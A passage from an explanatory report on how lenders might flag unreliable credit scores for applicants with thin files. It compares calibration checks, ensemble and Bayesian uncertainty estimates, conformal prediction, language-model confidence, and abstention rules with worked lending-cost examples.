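When the check does find an error, the lender can correct the predictions for the whole subgroup. Later applicants in that subgroup then get corrected scores and no longer need a flag. Checking calibration by subgroup is therefore better suited to repairing a model than to flagging applicants whose scores deserve less trust.

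Checking calibration by subgroup also can't identify a person whom the model misjudges inside a calibrated group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could give every member of a group the group's average risk and be perfectly calibrated, while hurting the members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this only if something in the data distinguishes those members. They write that when a group has too few past loans, or the recorded facts are too limited, the data "may be insufficient for multicalibration to provide meaningful guarantees."

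The 1,000 applicants with identical files are an extreme case. Any group the lender defines from the files must include all 1,000 or none of them, so no set of these groups would separate the half with a 2% risk from the half with an 18% risk.

If the lender obtained new data that separated the two halves, such as records of rent payments, the same check would work. The model would have predicted 50 defaults in each half, but the lender would find about 10 in one and 90 in the other.

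## Whether the model's own uncertainty estimate can flag them

An uncertainty estimate accompanies the predicted risk and should show how far a lender can rely on that prediction. A calibration check covers a group and can't be done until loans have ended, but an uncertainty estimate applies to one person and is available the day they apply. If these estimates rose as credit files got thinner, they would give lenders a warning about thin files that scores don't provide. Most estimates probably don't rise this way, because they measure a shortage of training examples, whereas a thin file contains too little information about the applicant.

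### Ensembles of retrained models

The most direct method is to build an ensemble. The lender draws, say, 100 random samples from its past loans, trains a model on each, and applies every model to the applicant. The average prediction becomes the score, and the spread of the predictions shows how much that score depends on which loans were in the training data.

The usual summary of the spread is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a predicted risk p, the entropy in bits is

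H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at a risk of 50%. An ensemble's total entropy splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of climate forecasts, follows the common practice of treating the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic. Here is the split for two ensembles of three models:

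| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| 2%, 10%, 18% | 0.469 bits | 0.430 bits | 0.039 bits |

Both ensembles give the applicant a 10% risk, so a lender that receives only the score can't tell which ensemble produced it. The second ensemble's disagreement is only 0.04 bits, but that is enough for a lender with a 4% cut-off to approve the applicant under one member and refuse under the other two.

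An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the lender will use the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that if the lender plans to use only one of the models, disagreement among the models reflects doubt about which one to choose. If the lender uses the whole ensemble, that doubt disappears and the same disagreement becomes part of the ensemble's ordinary entropy.

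### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, an assumption about which default rates are plausible, and updates it as loans end. With the uniform prior that O'Neill and Costello use, two defaults among 20 similar borrowers give an estimated risk of 13.6% with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. A hundred defaults among 1,000 such borrowers give 10.1% with a standard deviation of about 1 point. This calculation is too slow to do exactly for large models, so their builders approximate it, often with an ensemble.

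*Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also links fewer similar cases to greater epistemic uncertainty. The number of borrowers determines the standard deviation here, and the calculation doesn't use the number of facts in each borrower's file.

Some newer methods train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities, so that it estimates its own uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual way of training such networks does not reward faithful estimates of that uncertainty.

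If a network spreads its prediction evenly over 2%, 10% and 18%, as in the ensemble above, its average squared error is 0.0043 higher than if it had predicted only 10%, whether the applicant repays or defaults. This difference is the variance of the three predictions. Training reduces error, so it pushes the network to remove the spread. In the simplest case that Bengs and colleagues analyze, repeated tosses of one coin, the best-scoring network's prediction has no spread at any sample size, which indicates complete certainty. It would put the risk at exactly 10% whether two of 20 borrowers had defaulted or 100 of 1,000.

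Adding a penalty for moving away from a prior prevents this collapse. But then the modeler's choice of prior affects how uncertain the network appears to be, and there is no true value to check that uncertainty against. For this reason, Bengs and colleagues consider most estimates of epistemic uncertainty largely arbitrary.

### Do the estimates rise as files get thinner?

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with identical, nearly empty files, half had a 2% risk, half had an 18% risk, and the model predicted 10% for everyone. The table compares them with an applicant who has an unusual mix of accounts. (It treats each kind of file separately, as if the model learned about it only from borrowers with the same kind.)

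| | Nearly empty file | Unusual mix of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar borrowers in the training data | 1,000 | 20 |
| Default rate of that kind of borrower | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of retrained predictions | 0.9 points | 6.7 points |
| Average disagreement | 0.0007 bits | 0.04 bits |

Disagreement among the ensemble's models would flag the unusual applicant but miss people with nearly empty files, even though the predicted risk of 10% is 8 percentage points off for each of them. A full history would show whether each person's risk is 2% or 18%, lowering the average entropy from 0.469 to 0.411 bits. That reduction of 0.058 bits is about 80 times the disagreement. Retraining can't reveal this missing information, because every model in the ensemble learns the same average from the same kind of file.

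According to *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), epistemic uncertainty is low wherever the training data contain many similar cases. Nearly empty files have plenty of close matches, since two files with one new account each can differ in only a few ways. Longer files can differ in many more ways, so each has fewer close matches. Disagreement, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, might therefore even fall as files get thinner.

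Lee and colleagues write that there is often less data about marginalized groups, and that models therefore make less confident predictions about them. This is likely to be true if the training data include few members of the group. But if the data include many members with little recorded about each, the models may be as confident about them as about anyone else.

Total entropy responds somewhat more to missing data than disagreement does. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) studies simplified settings in which uncertainty grows as a model sees fewer facts. The nearly empty files fit this pattern, with 0.469 bits of entropy against an average of 0.411 for the same people with full histories. But total entropy would be a poor way to flag individuals. Someone whose long record shows an 18% risk has 0.680 bits, so a lender that flagged high entropy would flag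 that person before anyone with a nearly empty file.

Total entropy also depends only on the predicted risk, so it is the same for any two applicants with a predicted risk of 10%, however much data their files contain. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* uses a measure with the same weakness to decide how much weight to give the machine-learning part of its model. The measure is 4p(1 − p), where p is the risk predicted by the simpler part of the model, so it is 0.36 for every applicant with a predicted risk of 10%.

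Disagreement is better suited to finding people with rare combinations of features. In census data on incomes, O'Neill and Costello grouped people who matched on every recorded fact. Of the non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Disagreement could flag some of the people in these small groups.

But the model's uncertainty estimate could also miss them, because real models don't learn about each kind of file separately. If every model in an ensemble adds up points for the same attributes, they may all give similar, wrong predictions for someone unlike any past borrower. This is a particular risk for people the lender has always refused.

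No published study of credit files seems to plot any of these estimates against the number or age of a person's accounts, though lenders may have done so privately. The best indirect evidence is Blattner and Nelson's finding, described earlier, that a shortage of training examples explained little of their model's error. That finding doesn't prove that the models would agree about each person, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals.

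### How often retrained models disagree about a person

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured such disagreement using records on reoffending among US defendants. They compared the most accurate linear model with others nearly as accurate. One of these was 1% less accurate but gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all the models, the choice of model affected the prediction for 44% of people. The 44% is a worst case because Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse each person's prediction. Ordinary retraining would probably reverse fewer.

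Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did retrain models in the ordinary way, 101 times on random resamples of the training data. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the retrained models make the same yes-or-no prediction about a person. If a of the B models predict one outcome and b predict the other,

self-consistency = 1 − 2ab ÷ (B(B − 1))

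An even split gives a self-consistency of about 0.5, and a split of 80 to 21 gives 0.67. On the same kind of reoffending data, about half of people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which examples the model was trained on.

Predictions with low self-consistency were also wrong more often. On census data about incomes, predictions were wrong for close to 40% of people with a self-consistency below 0.75, compared with about 8% of the rest. But a person whose true chance of an outcome is near 50% is hard to predict with any model, and small changes in the model will move their prediction back and forth across a 50% cut-off. Much of the 40% could be due to people being near the cut-off rather than to anything the models had failed to learn.

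For applicants with nearly empty files, self-consistency depends heavily on the lender's cut-off. Retrained models produce risk estimates for them that cluster around 10%. If the lender approves people below 10%, about half of the models would approve these applicants and half would refuse them, so self-consistency is about 0.5. If the cut-off is 4%, practically every model refuses them and self-consistency is 1, although half of them have a 2% risk and deserve a loan. Cooper and colleagues themselves warn that models can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong.

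*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compares predicted risks directly, without a cut-off. It finds that models of similar quality can predict substantially different risks for the same person, and that marginalized people can be affected most.

Studies on credit data suggest that disagreement also depends on which models the lender compares. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) trained 1,000 models on a German credit dataset, changing only the random seed, and used them to score 200 people. When the requirements for including a model were stricter, more people had low self-consistency, meaning that the models often disagreed about them.

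Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, compared up to 20 models on each of nine public datasets, at least one of which covers a bank's marketing campaign rather than loans. Recalibration reduced disagreement among badly calibrated models, but it could increase both disagreement and calibration error among models that were already well calibrated, probably because it fitted noise in small samples. A lender that recalibrates its model may therefore change which applicants its uncertainty estimate flags.

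Cavus also found more disagreement about people with the rarer outcome, who in most loan data are the defaulters. This is unsurprising at the study's 50% cut-off, because repayers usually have predicted risks far below 50%, while a larger share of defaulters have predicted risks near it.

### Conformal prediction

A conformal method outputs a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability, and builds it to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which for loans could work like this:

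1. Choose an error rate, such as 10%, and set aside some past loans that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each of these loans a misfit score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model had given to what actually happened.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose misfit score would be at or below the threshold.

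If new applicants resemble the borrowers whose loans the lender set aside, the sets will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. This rate is called coverage.

A larger prediction set signals more uncertainty, but a loan has only two outcomes, so the set can contain only "repay", only "default", or both. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) calls this a coarse measure of uncertainty. It also notes that coverage holds only on average and can be much lower for some groups. The invented example below shows both problems for a model that predicts each group's average risk.

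| | Long files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicted and actual default rate | 4% | 16% |
| Misfit score if the person repays | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Misfit score if the person defaults | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Set, with one threshold for everyone | Repay | Repay |
| Coverage | 96% | 84% |
| Set, with a threshold for each group | Repay | Either |
| Coverage | 96% | 100% |

With a single threshold, everyone gets the set "repay". Overall coverage is 93.6%, above the 90% target, but the sets are wrong for 16% of people with thin files. In 2019, Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed calibrating each group separately so that every group reaches the target. Doing that here gives everyone with a thin file the set "either", which looks like the flag the lender wanted.

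However, the flag appears because the group's default rate is higher than the chosen error rate. If 9% of people with thin files defaulted, as in VantageScore's sample, all of them would get "repay" and none would be flagged. People with long histories and a 16% default rate would get "either", just like the people with thin files.

Equal coverage may not lead to equal decisions either. In experiments that Jesse Cresswell and colleagues published in 2024, people who saw conformal sets made decisions that benefited some groups more than others, and sets with equal coverage for every group widened the disparity.

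### Tabular foundation models

A lender can now get Bayesian-style predictions without training its own model. TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, is a network that comes already trained on a very large number of synthetic datasets, which act as its prior. The lender gives it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, plus a row for the new applicant, and it returns a probability.

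Researchers recommend such models for datasets with few rows, which is different from having little information in each row. *TabCUQ* (2026) argues that these models need uncertainty estimates because a result based on a small or medium-sized table may depend on which rows the table contains. Retraining an ensemble tests for the same dependence.

The estimates also vary in quality when there are few rows of data. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, an older Bayesian method, on problems with numerical outcomes. They scored each method's 95% intervals on width and on how badly they missed, with lower scores being better. On one function with ten inputs and 100 training rows, the Gaussian process scored 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46. On another with 400 rows, TabPFN scored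 0.50 and the Gaussian process 1.59. In a test on buckling with 40 rows, the Gaussian process was badly overconfident, and misses made up almost all of its score of 1.57. TabPFN's much wider intervals scored 0.66 and hardly ever missed.

The researchers concluded that Gaussian processes often gave better estimates when data were scarce, and that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates depend closely on the synthetic data it was trained on. Their test problems came mostly from engineering and mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would perform on loans.

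Two other papers extract epistemic uncertainty from TabPFN. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) does so by tracking how the model's predictions change as it takes in more rows. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) computes a set of plausible probabilities for each case and uses it to choose which additional training examples would improve the model most. A lender could use this to decide which kinds of borrower to learn more about, but it would help less in deciding which applicants need a longer record.

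### Language models that state their confidence

A language model can read an application as text, including the fact that the applicant's only account is seven months old. It can then estimate the risk of default and, if asked, give a level of confidence. This might seem to get around the limits of ensembles, because the model could give a lower level of confidence when information is missing.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) introduced software that turns rows of a table into questions for a language model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tested three small open models on loan repayment without giving them any example loans. Their AUCs were 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for boosted decision trees trained on the data. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that language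 models' explanations of their predictions on financial data often didn't reflect how they made those predictions, so a model's statement that it took a short history into account may not be reliable.

Across 31 datasets, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probabilities were poorly calibrated and often consistently too high or too low. Predictions closer to 0% or 100% still tended to be more accurate, which could help a lender separate easy cases from hard ones. But closeness to 0% or 100% shares entropy's drawback of depending only on the predicted risk.

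Researchers have also asked models how confident they are in their answers to general questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average and that models were most overconfident on hard tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Applicants with thin files most need flagging, but if they are also harder to judge, a model's stated confidence may be least reliable for them.

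The best test on credit so far, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated companies rather than consumers. The researchers generated short memos about the companies from a set of rules, so they could calculate the exact probability of default given what each memo revealed. They can hide facts one at a time, first the company's cash buffer and then the debts about to fall due.

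One test gave 16 models 25 example memos with outcomes and compared the models' stated probabilities with the true ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate on credit risk. In a separate test of two models, more examples improved both models' estimates of credit risk. But on a task about whether reviewers would accept a paper, the average error of one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, doubled as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50.

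All 16 models were tested with only the cash buffer hidden, so the comparison doesn't show whether their answers change appropriately as more facts are hidden. Even a perfect score would not give a lender the flag it needs. In one memo the true risk is 12.3%, and the benchmark counts an answer of 12.3% as free of error. But that figure alone doesn't show whether learning the cash buffer would barely change the risk or move it to 2% or 40%.

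van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did vary the amount of information. He gave GPT-4o-mini, an older model, quiz questions with all, part or none of the passage containing the answer, and asked each question ten times. He measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Among 148 questions that the model could answer reliably only with the passage, removing it cut accuracy to 5%, but confidence was still 52%.

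The entropy of the ten answers rose more clearly as the passage shrank, and van Buuren recommends it over confidence. That advantage would disappear for loans, because entropy and confidence always rank cases the same way when there are only two possible answers, such as "repay" and "default".

Both measures missed some errors. For about 10% of 400 questions, the model gave the right answer with the passage and the same wrong answer every time without it. When asked what "AFC" stood for without the passage, which was about American football, it consistently named the Asian football body. Like the ensemble scoring nearly empty files, the model lacked relevant information but still gave consistent answers.

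### Hiding part of a long file

A lender could try hiding information in its own records. It would take borrowers with long files, delete all but the most recent six months, and group the people whose shortened files look alike. Within each group, it could then compare the risks the model predicts from the full files.

Full-file predictions might be split evenly between 2% and 18% in one group, a standard deviation of 8 points, and between 9% and 11% in another, a standard deviation of 1 point. If both groups are large, the models in an ensemble trained on shortened files would make nearly the same prediction as one another for each person in either group. The comparison with full files would show that the short files leave out large differences in risk only in the first group.

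The lender could instead try to infer the mix of risks from the outcomes of several loans to each person. But Dai and colleagues found that with few outcomes per case, a method could match the pattern of outcomes well and still be far off about the underlying probabilities. Full files avoid this problem because the lender can already make a separate prediction from each one.

The main weakness of hiding history is that people with shortened files may differ from people whose files are really short. For example, someone who has borrowed for 20 years may differ from a 22-year-old or a recent immigrant even if their last six months look the same. The lender should compare the shortened files with real thin files that have since grown longer, though it would still learn nothing about people who never got a first loan.

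## Letting the model decline to predict

Once a lender can flag doubtful predictions, the simplest response is to withhold them and decide about those applicants another way. Researchers call this abstention. The model's coverage is the share of applicants who still get a prediction. Abstention makes sense only if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

### When declining costs less than guessing

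C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and declining to predict costs c. If the probability of default is p, a prediction of repayment is wrong with probability p and a prediction of default is wrong with probability 1 − p. The model should decline when both probabilities exceed c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as two cut-offs:

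- If p is below c, predict repayment.
- If p is between c and 1 − c, decline.
- If p is above 1 − c, predict default.

When c is 0.2, the model declines to predict if p, the probability of default, is between 20% and 80%. The estimate of p doesn't need to be exact, since 88% and 96% both lead to a prediction of default. When c is above 0.5, the model never declines, because even a random guess has a lower expected loss than declining.

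In lending, the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Suppose a lender earns $50 on each repaid loan and loses $950 on each default, so that it breaks even at a risk of 5%. Compared with the right decision, approving a defaulter costs $950 and refusing a good payer costs $50. If declining costs r dollars, for example in staff time to settle the case correctly, the expected costs are

approve: 950 × p
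refuse: 50 × (1 − p)
decline: r

Declining to predict is cheapest when p is between r ÷ 950 and 1 − r ÷ 50. If r is $40, the lender should decline to predict when p is between 4.2% and 20%. This range extends much further above 5% than below it because most of the people the lender refuses would have repaid. If r is above $47.50, the lender should never decline to predict, since an ordinary decision costs at most $47.50 in expected mistakes, which happens at a risk of exactly 5%.

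These costs depend on what else the lender could do with the money. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) uses a credit-scoring method that assumes a lender who refuses an applicant lends the money to an average customer instead. If that customer has a 3% risk of default, the lender expects to earn $20 from them. Refusing a good payer then costs $30 instead of $50, and the break-even risk falls from 5% to about 3%.

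Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. For example, if a model gives a 4% risk to people whose true risk is 12%, they fall just outside the band and the lender approves them without further review. When a model has estimated the probabilities from data, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing the cut-offs from the model's observed rates of right and wrong predictions.

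### Trading coverage for fewer mistakes

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two options for a lender that can't quantify how bad declining to predict is compared with making an error. The lender can set the coverage, which is the share of applicants the model makes predictions for, and minimize errors, or it can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage. A lender with enough staff to review 200 of every 1,000 applicants would set coverage at 80%.

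The invented lender below has the same costs as before and 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Predicted risk | Decision | Expected cost of mistakes, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | Approve | $9.50 |
| 200 | 4% | Approve | $38 |
| 200 | 8% | Refuse | $46 |
| 100 | 30% | Refuse | $35 |

It should decline on the most expensive group first, then work down.

| Groups declined | Coverage | Total expected cost of mistakes |
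|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $25,050 |
| 8% | 80% | $15,850 |
| 8% and 4% | 60% | $8,250 |
| 8%, 4% and 30% | 50% | $4,750 |

Declining to predict for each further group saves less per person. Chow showed that such diminishing returns are general, and the physics paper *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) draws the same conclusion from his result. If declining costs $40 per person, the lender should stop after the 8% group.

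Researchers usually plot coverage against accuracy rather than money. Accuracy is a poor measure for a lender that refuses applicants with a default risk above 5%, because 92% of those it refuses at a risk of 8% would have repaid. If every mistake counted equally, most of these refusals would be errors, and the model would have to decline to predict for almost everyone the lender now refuses.

### Why an entropy threshold flags the wrong applicants

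In a common design, the model declines to predict when the entropy of its prediction is above a threshold. *Unequal Uncertainty* applies this design to a hypothetical consumer lender. The lender's model predicts whichever outcome is more likely, so its cut-off is 50%. Entropy is also highest at 50%, so the threshold flags the predictions closest to the cut-off. But most lenders would lose money with a 50% cut-off, and with one of 5% or 10%, the same threshold flags the wrong people because it still selects the predictions closest to 50%.

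| Predicted risk | Entropy | Expected cost of mistakes at a 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 bits | $19 |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | $47.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | $45 |
| 30% | 0.88 bits | $35 |
| 50% | 1 bit | $25 |

A threshold of 0.8 bits flags people with a risk between about 24% and 76%, all of whom the lender would refuse anyway. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 bits would reach the borderline cases, but it would flag everyone with a risk between about 5% and 95%. That group includes nearly everyone the lender refuses and nobody it approves.

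*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains the mismatch by showing that a model that abstains should measure uncertainty with the same loss its users want to reduce. Entropy matches log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A lender that wants to reduce dollar losses should instead use the expected cost in the right-hand column, which peaks at the lending cut-off.

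Even that column probably overstates the value of declining to predict at 30%, because it counts every later decision as correct. A further check helps only if it can change the decision. To lower an applicant's estimated risk from 30% to 5%, the lender would need evidence about eight times as likely to come from a borrower who repays as from one who defaults, compared with 1.7 times as likely if the estimate started at 8%. A lender should therefore usually decline to predict only in a fairly narrow band around its cut-off, and it can set the width by testing how often a further check changes the decision.

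However, no band of predicted risk can single out applicants with thin files. Chow's rule treats the 1,000 applicants with nearly empty files, all predicted at 10%, the same as someone whose long file shows a true risk of 10%. A further check could change the decision only for the applicants with nearly empty files, half of whom have a 2% risk, so the lender has to consider how much data the file contains as well as the prediction.

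### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

A single threshold can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets, none about credit, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). The tasks were identifying hair color in photos, telling water birds from land birds, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, flagging toxic online comments, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

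Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients. They grouped the cases by correct answer and cue, trained ordinary models, and gradually raised the confidence required for a prediction. Neither the models nor the threshold used group membership.

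As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much worse:

| Dataset | Accuracy for the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|
| Hair color | Fell |
| Birds, X-rays and online comments | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| Sentence pairs | Rose, but more slowly than for other groups |

On the sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. But the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

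Letting a model decline to make its least confident predictions raises its accuracy only if those predictions are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 40 of the 100 people in a group, including 20 of the 40 people it is least confident about. If it declines to predict for those 40, it is correct for 20 of the remaining 60, and its accuracy falls from 40% to 33%.

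Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a prediction's margin as the model's confidence if the prediction is correct and minus that confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric shapes, abstaining more often steadily raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind. The researchers compared each model with a reference that matched its totals of correct and incorrect predictions but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The worst group can keep up with the reference only if it has enough borderline predictions for the model to decline. If the model is wrong for 30% of that group and 10% of everyone else, the group's share of borderline predictions must be at least three times everyone else's. The worst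 group rarely met this condition in simulations, and on the real datasets it did substantially worse than under the reference.

The numbers don't apply directly to lending, because these models used confidence around a 50% cut-off and the lender's cut-off is much lower. But good payers with nearly empty files face a similar risk. Of the 1,000 applicants above, a lender with a 5% cut-off wrongly refuses all 900 who would repay. If declining to predict costs $46, the lender does so only when the predicted risk is between 4.8% and 8%, so these applicants, at 10%, are refused without further review. Declining to predict helps people whose predicted risks are closer to the cut-off.

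### Attempts to make abstention fairer

Jones and colleagues repeated their tests with models trained to minimize error for the worst-off group instead of the average. Before abstention, these models had similar accuracy across groups. Abstention then consistently raised the worst group's accuracy, at about the same rate as in the reference, though small gaps remained in the bird and X-ray data. The method requires a group label for each training example, which is easy to provide if the groups are thin and thick files. But it probably can't make predictions equally accurate for both groups when the thin files lack the relevant facts. Blattner and Nelson's reweighted models, which also gave disadvantaged groups more influence in training, barely narrowed the gaps in credit data.

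A lender could also set a separate threshold for each group, although Hendrickx and colleagues note that this takes more data. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) illustrates when it might be needed. With one threshold, models of students' performance declined on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger students and 22% to 29% for older ones. The study attributes the difference between age groups mostly to older students getting harder questions. If so, using separate thresholds to equalize the rates would mean answering more hard cases and declining on more easy ones. Equalizing the rates for thin and thick files could have the same drawback.

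Another approach is to change how the model measures confidence. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by rating how well each text description fits. They compared the usual measure of confidence, the gap between the top two ratings, with the top rating alone.

The target coverage was 80%. On the bird photos, the usual measure left the least-covered group 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. The top rating cut this shortfall to 4–6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of objects in six kinds of surroundings, it reduced the shortfall for only two of the three models and raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

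Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to a confidence score makes abstention more even because the score becomes less informative. A proposed repair should therefore do better than noise. For one of the three models on the second dataset, the top rating did no better than noise.

They also prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. This is unlikely when the groups are defined by file thickness, because predictions for nearly empty files cluster around the group's average, while those for long files spread out. Any single band will therefore usually contain different shares of the two groups.

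### Declining only when the data rule out both answers

O'Neill and Costello argue that models with ordinary confidence thresholds decline to predict most often for people in small groups, which disproportionately include minorities. The method they proposed in June 2026 largely reverses this pattern. It groups people who match on every recorded fact and requires the same yes-or-no prediction for everyone in a group. It then tests whether the data are compatible with "yes" for the whole group or "no" for the whole group.

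If three people in a group of six have some trait, the sample is too small to rule out either answer, so the method uses evidence from larger, overlapping groups to choose one. If 51 people in a group of 100 have the trait, the data rule out both answers and the method makes no prediction.

| Dataset | Share declined | Accuracy on the rest | Best other model on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
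| Reoffending | 9.6% | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Bank marketing | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the method would work on new people. O'Neill and Costello measured them on the same data they had used to fit the method, while the other models had trained on 80% of it. The reoffending data contain 5,388 people in 1,485 groups, an average of fewer than four per group. A method fitted to the outcomes in such small groups can match them well without learning anything that applies to other people. The researchers leave a test on held-out data to future work.

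The method would decline to predict for the 1,000 people with nearly empty files, since their 100 defaults rule out both "everyone repays" and "everyone defaults". O'Neill and Costello suggest treating such cases as a sign that the lender needs more facts, which is correct here. But for a group of 20 people with an unusual mix of accounts, two of whom defaulted, the method could still predict that everyone repays. By its formula, the chance of no defaults among another 20 such people is about 12%, far too high to rule that prediction out.

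But the test is a poor fit for loans, because a lender doesn't need everyone in a group to repay. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people with identical long files defaulted. The lender should approve such applicants, since their 4% risk is below its 5% cut-off. But the method would estimate the chance of no defaults among another 1,000 at about 3 in 10 trillion, so it would decline to predict. To be useful in lending, it would have to test whether the group's default rate is clearly above or below the cut-off. It would then predict for large groups whose rate is clearly on one side, including the 1,000 people with nearly empty files and a 10% default rate, so it would no longer flag them.

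### Credit scoring already abstains

Credit scoring has used abstention for decades. When a file falls below FICO's minimum requirements, the lender gets no score. In 2020, about 25 million American adults had credit records that were unscored under the model the CFPB used. Hendrickx and colleagues call minimum requirements like these a separated rejector, meaning a filter that determines whether a case reaches the model. Because the filter is applied to the file instead of the predicted risk, it can respond directly to missing information.

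After declining to predict, the lender still has to decide what happens to the applicant. Here are three options for the 1,000 people with nearly empty files. The last assumes that a $10 check would identify the half with a 2% risk.

| After abstention | Loans made | Good payers refused | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 900 | $0 |
| Approve everyone | 1,000 | 0 | −$50,000 |
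| Check everyone for $10 each | 500 | 410 | $5,000 |

The model abstains on the same people in every row, so its coverage and accuracy are identical. Only the lender's next step differs.

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that let the cost of declining to predict depend on the true outcome, which makes the first row easy to interpret. If people without a prediction never get a loan, declining to predict costs $50 for a good payer and nothing for a defaulter. Refusing the loan has the same costs, so declining to predict amounts to refusing.

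The evidence on how lenders treat people without scores is mostly indirect. Some mortgage programs accept them if the lender documents other payments, such as rent, which takes more work than looking up a score. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York expected newly scored people to see little immediate change in their access to credit, which suggests that, for most of them, having no score leads to much the same result as having a low one. But if VantageScore is right that some of them might now qualify for a mortgage, the missing score itself may have been an obstacle.

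A lender that refuses everyone without a score treats FICO's "credit retired" group the same as people who stopped borrowing after financial trouble, although it could often tell them apart by checking their old credit records.

Applicants can lose out even if the lender doesn't refuse them. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that when a lender withholds a prediction, the applicant waits longer and depends more on which loan officer they get. This argument is based on legal and practical reasoning, not on loan data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution cites uncertainty to avoid people it would rather not serve. An audit of only scored applicants would miss this, so audits should also record how long unscored applicants waited, how many got loans, and how those borrowers repaid.

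## Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer

When a case is too uncertain for the model to make a prediction, the lender can pass the application to a loan officer. This helps only if the officer can predict repayment more accurately than the model can.

### What a reviewer can add to an empty file

A reviewer who opens a credit file with a single account sees only the data that the model used. To make a better decision, the reviewer needs documents that the model didn't have, such as bank statements or a lease, or an explanation from the applicant of why the file is so thin, such as having arrived from abroad last year or always having paid in cash.

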